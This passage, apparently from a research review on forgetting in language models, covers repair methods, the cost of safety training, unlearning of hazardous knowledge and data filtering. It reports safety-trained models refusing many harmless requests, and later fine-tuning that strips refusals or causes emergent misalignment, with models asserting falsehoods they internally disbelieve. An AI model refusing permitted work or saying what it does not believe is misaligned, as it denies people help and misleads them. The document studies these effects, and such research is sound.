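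The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had at the same accuracy on new ones, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training. The products run also shows that an ability can be masked even if it never comes back by itself.

Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent masking in their model of fictitious people. They found that the first 150 steps of new training mainly undid what had taught the model to answer the old questions, and that the lowest layers were important to this reversal. Freezing those layers raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while other methods reached at most 22%. Even 44% is far below the 96% that brief retraining recovered, so much of the surviving knowledge remained inaccessible.

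### Two repair methods

Two methods from 2026 try to restore old abilities without giving up the new one. The first, by Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, needs no training data. For each table of weights, a computer

1. subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned weights;
2. splits the difference into patterns;
3. discards every pattern weaker than a cutoff, which for a square table is about 2.86 times the median strength;
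4. adds the remaining patterns to the original weights.

In one table that Abro and Tahir examined, this kept 30 of 3,072 patterns. They argue that the strong patterns carry the new skill and that the weak ones are mostly noise from training.

They fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion weights, on seven tasks each and gave every resulting model nine other tests. Where a score had fallen by at least three points, the repair recovered 80.9% of the loss on average, while keeping 97.3% of the score on the new task. Fine-tuning had also raised many scores on the nine tests, and the repair kept 73.1% of those gains. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights recovered 76.3% of the losses and kept 97.5% of the new-task score, but it kept only 55.8% of those gains.

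The worst loss came from training a Qwen model on medical questions:

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Spectral Unforgetting | Plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Harder mathematics | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% | 59.2% |
| Medical questions | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 75.4% |

A repair that keeps 97.3% of a score can keep less than 97.3% of what training added. On the medical questions, the original model already scored 84% as high as the fine-tuned one, so a repair that removed all the medical training would still keep 84% of the score. In this case, though, both methods kept the whole gain.

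Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest pattern, while Abro and Tahir keep the strongest patterns and remove the weak ones. Both results can be right if different kinds of training cause different damage. Palit and colleagues' new facts pushed the model towards the same group of answers, which would produce one strong, harmful pattern. Noise spread over many weak patterns would fit the slow damage that Luo and colleagues describe.

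The other method does not change the fine-tuned weights. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small side network that reads the model's internal activity and adds a correction just before the output layer. A gate sets how much of the correction to apply, based on the prompt. The side network adds about 0.13% to the number of weights.

To avoid training a new side network for every model, the researchers first trained one for each of nine models fine-tuned on different subjects. They used labelled general examples to train the side networks to correct answers, and trained the gates to open for general prompts and close for prompts on the model's special subject. They also recorded how each model's activity differed from the original model's on 150 general prompts, then trained another network to produce a suitable side network from those differences. This network could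 do the same for a model fine-tuned on a new subject without further training.

In the main test, on six models, the average score on 15 general tests was about 82% of the original level before the repair and 93.4% after it, which closed roughly three fifths of the gap. The models kept 99.5% of their score on the special subjects. The general average rose from 54.0 to 61.2 in the Qwen models (originally 63.3) and from 45.3 to 51.2 in the Llama models (originally 57.1).

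### Did the repair supply the ability?

Either repair method could have taught the model the abilities it seemed to recover. Tang and colleagues trained their side networks on labelled examples from the same 15 kinds of test that they used to measure recovery. On one test, a Qwen model scored 51.4 originally, 59.9 after fine-tuning and 70.4 after the repair. The model had lost nothing on that test, so the repair must have taught it something new. Adding a similar side network to the original model would show how much of the improvement on the other tests also came from new learning.

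Spectral Unforgetting uses no examples, but it starts from a copy of the original weights, which already contain the old abilities. Its success therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still had them. The repair took at most three minutes on one processor, but its speed doesn't show this either, because restoring a deleted file from a backup is also quick.

Zheng and colleagues' test on held-out people avoids both problems, because the retraining examples contained none of the tested facts and nobody restored any old weights. The spontaneous recovery in OLMo is good evidence for the same reasons.

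Held-out questions are less useful for skills, because practice on some multiplication problems helps with others even in a network that has never multiplied. To show that a skill survived, researchers need to give the same practice to a comparable network that never had the skill, as the speech study did for a first language.

### Recovery and crowding out

If a repaired model has both the old ability and the new skill and is no larger than before, the new skill did not crowd out the old ability, whether that ability survived training or was restored from a copy. Spectral Unforgetting keeps the new skill without enlarging the model, so most of the losses it repaired were not caused by crowding out. The losses it failed to repair might have been, but a better method might repair those too. In the medical example, plain averaging recovered more of the school mathematics with almost no loss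 of the new skill.

HyperRepair is weaker evidence because it adds about 10 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, these could store about 20 million bits, so its success doesn't show that the original network had room for everything. Both methods also repaired models after fairly small amounts of fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could learn a large new body of facts without losing old ones.

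A lasting loss does not prove that new abilities crowded out the old one either. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiment, fine-tuning introduced no new rules that could have needed the old ones' space, but the model gradually lost its ability to interpret forms missing from the fine-tuning data. When the researchers penalized changes to the original weights, the model still stopped producing those forms but could keep the ability to interpret them.

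## What does safety training cost, and does later training undo it?

Developers usually teach a language model to refuse dangerous requests late in its training, when it can already write, translate and solve problems. Like any other fine-tuning, this can damage earlier skills. The damage is called the safety tax or alignment tax, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define as a difference in scores on general tests:

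safety tax = score before safety training − score after it

A negative tax means that the model improved. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a sacrifice that safety training "will inevitably" cause. If a loss were inevitable, the cause would have to be crowding out or a direct conflict between safety and other skills. If the cause is overwriting or masking, a better training method could make the same model safe without that loss.

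### The first measurements

In 2021 the alignment tax seemed to be a problem only for small models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. Before each request they inserted 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of writing Python code, these conversations made the smaller models' scores much worse but improved the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion weights. They also made the models slightly worse at predicting text, by nearly the same amount at every size.

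The coding result is weak evidence about the effects of training, because the conversations were part of the prompt and no weights changed. A prompt cannot overwrite or crowd out an ability, so the small models' coding ability was only masked. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might still reduce performance in large models.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 models, the largest of which had 175 billion weights, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning then changes the first model's weights to favour answers that the second model scores highly. People greatly preferred the resulting InstructGPT models to GPT-3, but the training had made them worse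 at reading comprehension, choosing the most likely ending to a passage, and translating French into English.

Mixing GPT-3's pretraining text into the new training reduced all of these losses. The model became better than GPT-3 at choosing endings but stayed behind on the other tests. A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It held back the new training and never fully restored reading comprehension. The KL penalty that Marek and colleagues used did better than replay, but it applied to predictions on general text. The usual RLHF penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, which may have little in common with a reading test.

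Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained a model with 3 billion weights to be helpful and harmless, and tested its other abilities as training went on. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common sense improved at first and then declined. The researchers tried several remedies, including stopping early, penalising weight changes and using low-rank adapters. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly all the others. It also beat replay on two of three kinds of test, even when the researchers replayed four times as much old text as there was new data. The replayed text was still only about 0.01% of the pretraining text, so the model may have had no practice at many old skills.

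Some of the loss of old skills was avoidable. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the lowest third of the layers, both the reward and the scores on old skills rose. When they averaged different layers in different proportions in a chat model with 7 billion weights, its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. The averaged model was no larger than the original, so crowding out cannot explain the losses that averaging reversed. Some loss remained in their experiments, however.

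### A larger tax on reasoning

Safety training can also disrupt the long chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had made by training a Qwen chat model on worked solutions. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 dangerous questions with safe responses, drawn from one of two datasets. Every response in DirectRefusal had the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Each response in SafeChain had a long chain of thought about the particular question.

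The table shows accuracy on three tests and the share of 1,000 new dangerous questions that the model answered harmfully, as judged by another model.

| Stage | Competition maths | Graduate science | Broader maths | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
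| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Safety training on the DirectRefusal dataset lowered the model's score on reasoning tests by 30.9 points, while training on SafeChain lowered it by 7.1. After DirectRefusal, the model scored worse than the original chat model had before it learned to reason. Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers teach reasoning first and safety second.

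Their results for two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, however, suggest that becoming safer doesn't itself reduce a model's ability. If it did, the models that became safer should have lost more. After SafeChain training, s1.1 lost 7.1 points on graduate science and gave about half as many harmful answers. LIMO, another of the models, lost 8.1 points and became no safer, with harmful answers at 29.5% before and 30.5% after. A DeepSeek model lost only 1.0 point, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the LIMO result shows that safety training can lower a model's scores without making it safer.

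The SafeChain responses came from a larger DeepSeek model. Huang and colleagues suggest that the smaller DeepSeek model lost so little because these responses resembled its own output.

### Examples in the model's own words

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 rewrite the reasoning and answer from each safety example in its own words. They replaced rewrites that rambled or commented on the task with the original text, then fine-tuned the model on the result. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of dangerous requests.

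| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original examples | Reasoning, rewritten examples | Safe responses, original examples | Safe responses, rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the training examples recovered about three quarters of the accuracy lost to safety training with DirectRefusal, more than half with R1-ACT and a fifth with STAR-1, and safety fell little or not at all. In a separate experiment with 600 DirectRefusal examples, accuracy rose as more of them were rewritten, from 29.0% when none were to 66.4% when all were.

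They also trained a low-rank adapter on the rewritten DirectRefusal examples, at a fifth of the learning rate. The model then responded safely 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, which was no measurable loss. A developer can merge the adapter into the original weights, so a model of the same size can hold both skills. Training on the original examples with the same settings did not change the refusal scores, so the settings alone did not make the model safe.

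### Protecting skills during training

Another approach keeps the safety examples and changes the training step. To reduce conflict between gradients, Sun, Zhang and colleagues remove the part of each safety gradient that would affect chosen general skills. They compute gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers and turn them into two directions, u₁ and u₂, which have length 1 and lie at right angles. If g is the safety gradient, the model trains on

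g − (g · u₁) u₁ − (g · u₂) u₂

The remainder is at right angles to both directions, so a very small step should leave the loss on those examples unchanged. Larger steps can still raise it because the loss surface is curved, and skills that the examples don't cover are not protected. The directions also go out of date as the weights change, so they need to be recalculated regularly.

The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 10,000 safety examples. All the scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

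| Test | Before | Plain safety training | With projection | With general examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 | 53.4 |
| Broad knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 69.9 |
| Short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Resistance to misleading wording | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| Handling harmful requests safely | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 70.4 |

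Projection restored most of the instruction-following score while slightly reducing safety, but it did not improve resistance to misleading wording. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, it recovered only about a third of the loss in instruction following. This fits the researchers' view that conflicting gradients are only one cause of the tax.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines projection with reinforcement learning, which usually causes less forgetting than imitation. It mixes safety training with problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. A program checks the mathematical answers and runs the code. For safety, another language model grades whether the reasoning considers the danger, the whole response is free of harmful content, the answer agrees with the reasoning, and any refusal offers a useful alternative. The paper calls all these checks and grades verifiable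 rewards, though the safety grades depend on the other model's judgement.

The full method raised the average safety score of a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the model's average on five general tests fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. Standard reinforcement learning with a single safety reward reached 78.7% on safety and 61.8% on the general tests, so reinforcement learning alone did not prevent a loss of general ability. In models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights, the full method slightly raised the general average.

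These averages may understate the loss from safety training. The 7-billion-weight model's score on one coding test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, even though its training included code. Practice on mathematics and code may also have raised some scores and hidden a loss caused by the safety part. A comparison with a copy that had the same practice but no safety training would measure that loss. The coding score was even lower after training without the general problems (30.1%) or without projection (32.5%), so both parts of the method seem to help.

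### Is safety really the cause?

A DirectRefusal example differs from a reasoning model's normal output because it refuses, uses someone else's words, and has only one line of reasoning. Training on 1,000 such examples may teach a model to stop thinking early on any question, and its maths score would then collapse even if it could still do the maths.

Xie and colleagues found signs of this. Before training, their model answered every one of a set of harmless questions that look dangerous. After training on DirectRefusal, it answered only 49.8% of them and often repeated phrases from the training examples. The researchers think these phrases are also why its responses to maths problems shared so few words with the original model's. If so, the model got some problems wrong because it refused to solve them, which is masking. Scoring only the problems it attempted would show how much of the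 tax this explains.

Rewriting the examples does not settle the cause either, because it can change their length and variety as well as their style. None of the three studies of reasoning models included a control that used harmless questions in the same format as the safety training. For this control, researchers could use the same training settings on a copy of the model, with 1,000 harmless questions that each have the same fixed line of thought and a short answer, written by the same outside source as the safety examples. If reasoning fell by 30 points again, refusing would not be the cause. They could train another copy on refusals written in the model's own style and at its usual length. If that copy still lost reasoning ability, learning to refuse would be part of the cause.

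The evidence so far suggests that unfamiliar, repetitive examples and harsh training settings are the main causes of the loss in reasoning ability from safety training. When models trained on the same dangerous questions, the size of the loss varied greatly with how the responses were written, and gentle training on familiar examples caused no measurable loss. Joshi and colleagues found the same sensitivity to training settings when models learned skills unrelated to safety.

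Refusing harmless requests is a different problem, and it does seem to come from safety training. "How do I kill a process on my computer?" resembles a dangerous question but needs a different response. Learning to refuse dangerous questions then interferes with answering harmless ones like this, as Hiratani's analysis of similar tasks would predict.

Safety training can make a model refuse many more harmless requests, which tests of mathematics and coding don't measure. In the *SAVeR²* experiments, the original 7-billion-weight model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, while the model trained without harmless examples refused 47.7%. The second model seems to be the one with the 64.8% general average, because its safety scores are the same. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless examples to the training, refusals of harmless requests fell to 22.3%, but the model's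 average on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0% to 96.1%.

### When later training weakens refusals

Training can also damage safety unintentionally. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen chat model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of dangerous questions. Three reasoning models built from it, which their developers had trained to solve problems, gave harmful answers to 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion weights and likewise found that further training and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) may systematically weaken safety.

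Ordinary data can have this effect too. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, cite earlier work in which harmless-looking training examples led to harmful behaviour. In their own experiments, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights stopped refusing after training on everyday questions with slightly wrong answers.

One likely reason is that such training data contains no dangerous requests, so the loss does not rise when the model stops refusing them. The examples also show a model answering every question, which may teach the model to comply more generally.

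A model may keep the ability to refuse even after later training makes it less safe. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning model on ten safety examples, and its share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%, depending on the dataset. They concluded that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. But refusing is easy to learn, so ten examples might also be enough to teach it from scratch. Fine-tuning a model that has had no safety training on the same examples would test this.

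The recovered refusals were also poorly targeted. After ten examples, the model answered only 30% to 52% of the harmless questions that looked dangerous.

### Emergent misalignment

Further training can also change a model's behaviour on questions unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmful examples in one narrow area could make a model behave badly in many others. They called this emergent misalignment. Other researchers later produced it by training models on bad medical advice or risky financial advice.

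Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that training on false answers can cause misalignment even when the answers aren't harmful. They trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, sorted into five levels by how wrong they were. For comparison, they also trained it on correct answers. They then asked it unrelated open-ended questions and used another model to judge the replies. The share of misaligned replies was 4% after training on the mildest errors in mathematics and more than 60% after training on the worst.

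The model's knowledge of the right answer was masked rather than forgotten. It gave wrong answers in its own words, but when it had to choose from a list, it still gave the true answer a higher probability than the false ones.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers changed one fact at a time, such as the result of the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. For each of 12 facts, they made a true dataset and two false ones, all answering the same kinds of question. They generated one false dataset by instructing a model to assert the falsehood, and the other by giving a model a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. They removed both prompts before training.

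They then used a probe to score how true the model took various statements to be:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false ones) / spread of scores on unrelated prompts

After training on the instructed falsehoods, every model asserted the false fact, but some still represented the true one as more likely. Those models were the most misaligned. On one set of questions, the correlation was 0.96, excluding an exception about Pluto. The coherent stories changed the models' beliefs more and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The researchers suggest that learning to say what it does not believe makes a model misaligned. This explanation is plausible but not yet established, because the study covered few facts and the two datasets also differ in wording.

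General abilities changed much less than behaviour. The researchers tested them for two facts, the referendum and Germany's legalisation of cannabis, with one training run for each dataset. Scores on a broad test of knowledge stayed within about one point of the untrained model's. Training on the true version of a fact lowered instruction-following scores somewhat, and training on the false version lowered them five to eight points further. Scores for helping with harmful requests stayed close to zero in every case, so a model can give misaligned answers to ordinary questions and still refuse harmful requests.

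One false fact takes up almost no room in a model with 27 billion weights, so crowding out cannot explain why training on it caused broad misalignment. Training on the same questions with true answers did not cause misalignment, which shows that the falsehood was responsible. Studies of the safety tax need the same kind of comparison.

### How the four predictions fare

The evidence from safety training again suggests that an old skill's strength alone does not protect it. After training on 1,000 short refusals, s1.1-32B's score on the broader maths test fell from 91.6% to 48.8%.

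It is less clear whether losses fall mainly on skills that are weak or still growing. The most fragile skills were often those the model had learned last. Reasoning training weakened refusals, and safety training then weakened reasoning, while broad knowledge from pretraining fell by only 1.5 points when Sun, Zhang and colleagues used plain safety training. This partly fits the prediction, but multiple-choice knowledge tests may also be less sensitive than other tests to changes in how a model answers.

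Models tend to keep skills that stay in the training mix, if the examples are of the right kind. Adding pretraining text restored much of InstructGPT's lost performance, and mixing in general problems helped the *SAVeR²* model keep its reasoning ability. But the general examples used by Sun, Zhang and colleagues made instruction following worse than safety training alone did. The same pattern implies that developers should include some refusals in any later training, along with harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

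The prediction that some old skills will improve has only weak support. InstructGPT became better than GPT-3 at choosing the ending of a passage, but only after extra training on pretraining text. The common-sense scores that Lin and colleagues measured are a better example because they rose without that extra text, but further training reversed the gain.

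## What else does a model lose when it is made to unlearn something?

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests but leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge. Forgetting is the goal here, but it can spread to knowledge the model should keep. For example, a developer who wants a model to know nothing about biological weapons still wants it to answer a nurse's questions about vaccines.

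Researchers often measure the success of unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without the most sensitive details. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. TOFU, another test, uses facts about fictitious authors. According to *ICCU* (2026), a model must be trained on TOFU's facts before it can unlearn them, whereas it learns much of the WMDP material in ordinary pretraining. Invented facts have few links to anything else a model has learned, so TOFU is probably a less demanding test of side effects. A third test, MUSE, uses Harry Potter books and BBC news. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) explains that MUSE checks whether a model can still recite the removed text, whether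 it retains the knowledge in it, and how well it answers questions about material it was meant to keep.

To check for wider damage, researchers usually add MMLU, a general test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law.

### Raising the loss

The most direct method runs gradient descent backwards. Each step moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the unwanted text, which is why researchers call it gradient ascent. To protect everything else, developers often combine it with ordinary training on text they want to keep:

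total loss = α × (loss on text to keep) − (loss on unwanted text)

The number α sets the balance between the two. The loss on the unwanted text has no upper limit. It reaches 13.8 when the model gives the next token a probability of one in a million, and keeps rising as the probability falls. Training can therefore keep lowering the total by making the unwanted text less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it. Each step may damage something else.

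In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured the damage from gradient ascent without the protective first term. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics, made 100 sets of 50 passages, and had a Llama model with 8 billion weights unlearn one set at a time. The model's perplexity (the number e raised to the power of the average loss) rose 5.2-fold on the removed passages, 3.8-fold on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4-fold on passages about other topics. This means the average loss rose more than half as much on other topics as on the removed passages.

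The researchers also wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 9.3 percentage points on questions about the removed text, 3.6 points on questions about the same topic and 2.9 points on questions about other topics. Related knowledge suffered only slightly more than unrelated knowledge, so most of the side effects were general damage.

Two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, did far less harm. NPO makes smaller updates as the unwanted text becomes less likely, and UNDIAL trains the model on its own predictions, adjusted to make the unwanted tokens less likely. But both methods also removed much less, raising perplexity on the text to be removed by only 5% to 65%, so the smaller harm doesn't show that they were more precise.

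Also training on text the model should still handle well does not guarantee a good result either. Li and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. One method, LLMU, raises the loss on unwanted text while also training on normal text. It barely lowered the WMDP biology score, from 63.7% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.33 to 1.00, the bottom of the scale. Another method, SCRUB, alternates between training the model to differ from the original in its predictions on unwanted text and training it to stay close to the original on other text. It lowered the biology score to 43.8%, but the model could no longer hold a conversation, scoring 1.43 on MT-Bench. Better settings might have improved these results, since SCRUB was designed for image classifiers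 and Li and colleagues were comparing both methods with their own.

### Scrambling the activity

Their own method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), works on the activity inside the model instead of its output. Before training, they choose one layer and a random direction u. At each step of training, a computer

1. runs the model on unwanted text and measures how far the layer's activity is from c × u, where c is a large number;
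2. runs it on ordinary Wikipedia text and measures how far the layer's activity is from the original model's;
3. adjusts the weights of that layer and the two before it to reduce both distances.

In symbols, averaging over tokens:

forget loss = |activity on unwanted text − c × u|²

retain loss = |activity on text to keep − original activity|²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

When the model processes text about a hazardous topic, the layer now produces strong activity in a meaningless direction, which the later layers can't use. The forget loss cannot fall below zero, so it has an end point, unlike the loss in gradient ascent.

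RMU lowered Zephyr's score on hazardous biology close to chance, while its MMLU score fell by only one point. Li and colleagues also used RMU to remove whole school and university subjects. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning.

| Removed | Removed subject | Related subject | All MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | Hazardous biology: 63.7% → 31.2% | Virology: 52.4% → 25.9% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
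| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |

If we subtract the 25% that guessing would earn from each score, the model lost about 97% of its knowledge of virology, 74% of its jurisprudence and 21% of its econometrics. Its raw score in college biology, which is a little further from the target than virology, fell from 68.1% to 63.2%, a loss of 11% by the same measure. Some of the virology loss may be appropriate, since many of the WMDP questions are about viruses, but Li and colleagues regard it as a side effect.

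The MMLU average hides most of this, because a fall of 26.5 points in one of 57 subjects lowers a simple average by less than half a point. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) designed RippleBench to show what such averages miss. They collected Wikipedia articles related to the topics in the WMDP biology questions, from close neighbours to barely connected ones, and had a language model write about 350,000 questions on them. They then tested eight versions of a Llama model, each made with a different unlearning method. All eight lost the most accuracy on questions close to the target topics and less on more distant ones, although earlier reports had found only minimal losses on MMLU for the same methods.

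How quickly the damage faded with distance depended on the unlearning method. Accuracy recovered smoothly with a method called ELM, but stayed low even for distant topics with gradient difference, which uses the kind of loss described above. The curves were nearly the same in three other models with 7 to 34 billion weights, so the researchers attribute them to the method rather than the model.

Rinberg and colleagues also found that accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the same topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than concepts. The training text may be part of the reason. Li and colleagues did not train on the test questions, but for biology, the text they used for unlearning was the set of papers from which experts had written those questions. A low WMDP score may therefore exaggerate how much a model has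 unlearned about the subject as a whole.

RMU mostly preserves fluency. Zephyr's conversation score fell from 7.33 to 7.10, and the scores of two larger models fell by 0.06 and 0.13. Such scores can miss changes in particular kinds of answer. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after it had unlearned Harry Potter. The model behaved much as before on most prompts, but there was a mild effect when it had to complete sentences about other named people and things. It more often left blanks, gave vague answers or got facts wrong.

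A model can even pass these tests without any change to its weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that redirects Zephyr's activity while it answers. The model's score on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU fell from 58.9% to 58.1%, about the same as with RMU. The method masks knowledge by design and leaves all of it in the weights, so WMDP and MMLU scores can't show whether knowledge has been removed or only masked.

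### Why damage follows relatedness

The formula for the effect of a training step explains much of this pattern. Gradient ascent takes the step backwards, which reverses the sign of the first term. If p is the gradient for the other text and q the gradient for the unwanted text, then

change in loss on the other text ≈ +η (p · q) + ½ η² (q · Hq)

Unlearning a text therefore hurts performance on related texts by about as much as learning it would have helped. For unrelated texts, the damage comes mainly from the curvature term, which grows with the square of the distance the weights move. This probably explains why gradient ascent, which can move the weights a long way, also does so much damage to unrelated topics. Superposition may add to the damage, since features for unrelated things can overlap slightly.

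*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) illustrates how unlearning one fact can damage other knowledge. A model can make "Paris" a less likely ending to "The capital of France is" by forgetting that fact, but also by forgetting what a capital is, or that an answer should follow the word "is". Nothing in the training favors the first. When the researchers made a model unlearn France's capital, they disrupted its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84% as strongly as the fact they were targeting.

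Su and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict the damage from the texts alone, before any unlearning. For gradient ascent on Llama, their model's predictions explained up to 71% of the variation in damage on a topic not used in its training. The most useful predictors were measures of similarity between the removed text and the test text. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) likewise found that performance fell most on examples that produced internal activity closest to that produced by the removed material.

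This fits Hiratani's finding that a second task does most harm when it requires new answers to familiar inputs. Sentences about the capitals of France and Spain are almost identical, but unlearning requires a wrong answer about one country and a right answer about the other. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't usually create this conflict, which may be why the reasoning model QwQ lost far less in mathematics, the subject closest to its training, than on sports and films. Learning to read doesn't create this conflict either, because children aren't rewarded for getting faces wrong. The prediction from reading that related skills suffer most is therefore correct for unlearning, but for a different reason.

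If the knowledge closest to the target is most at risk, the model should also practise it most. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes drawing kept examples more often from the material nearest to the target. Li and colleagues had prepared general biology papers as text to keep, but found that RMU worked better with Wikipedia text, because the model could relearn the removed knowledge from text too close to the target. As a result, nothing in the training showed the model where hazardous virology ended and ordinary virology began.

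### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by removing the material from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter discarded every document containing at least two listed terms linked to biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their weak filter did the same in that stage, but in a shorter final stage it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept many of them.

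| Training data | Hazardous biology | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The first column uses only WMDP questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. General ability hardly changed, and differences of a point or two between separately trained models may be luck. The strongly filtered model's slightly lower MMLU score could also be due to the harmless documents the filter removed.

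The filtered models lacked facts about the subject but could still reason about it. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage that contained the answer to a question. Models treated with circuit breaking, which resembles RMU in scrambling activity on unwanted text, often failed even when given such a passage. This is an advantage for safety, but it means the method damaged the models' ability to read about the topic as well as their memory of it.

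Even perfect filtering makes a model worse at related subjects, because the model can't transfer what it never learned. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with models of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. When they left out only the articles classified as biology, about 4% of the text, the model became slightly better at general topics such as history and culture, since it spent more of its training on them. But it became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it had trained on all of them. It was worse at medicine because it knew less biology, not because an unlearning step had damaged it.

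Filters also miss some hazardous documents and remove harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. It argues that models can learn a good deal from short stretches of hazardous text, and that removing every document that contains one would also remove a lot of harmless material.

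### Weights made to be deleted

A developer can also train on everything but confine the unwanted knowledge to weights that are easy to delete. This is called gradient routing, after *Gradient Routing* (2024), which proposed controlling which weights each piece of training data is allowed to change. Shilov and colleagues developed a version of it for their Wikipedia models. In every layer they set aside a small group of units, 64 of the 4,096 hidden units and one of the 32 attention heads, and then

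- let articles labelled as biology change only the weights of this group;
- switched the group off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without it;
- trained all the weights as usual on the remaining articles;
- set the group's weights to zero at the end.

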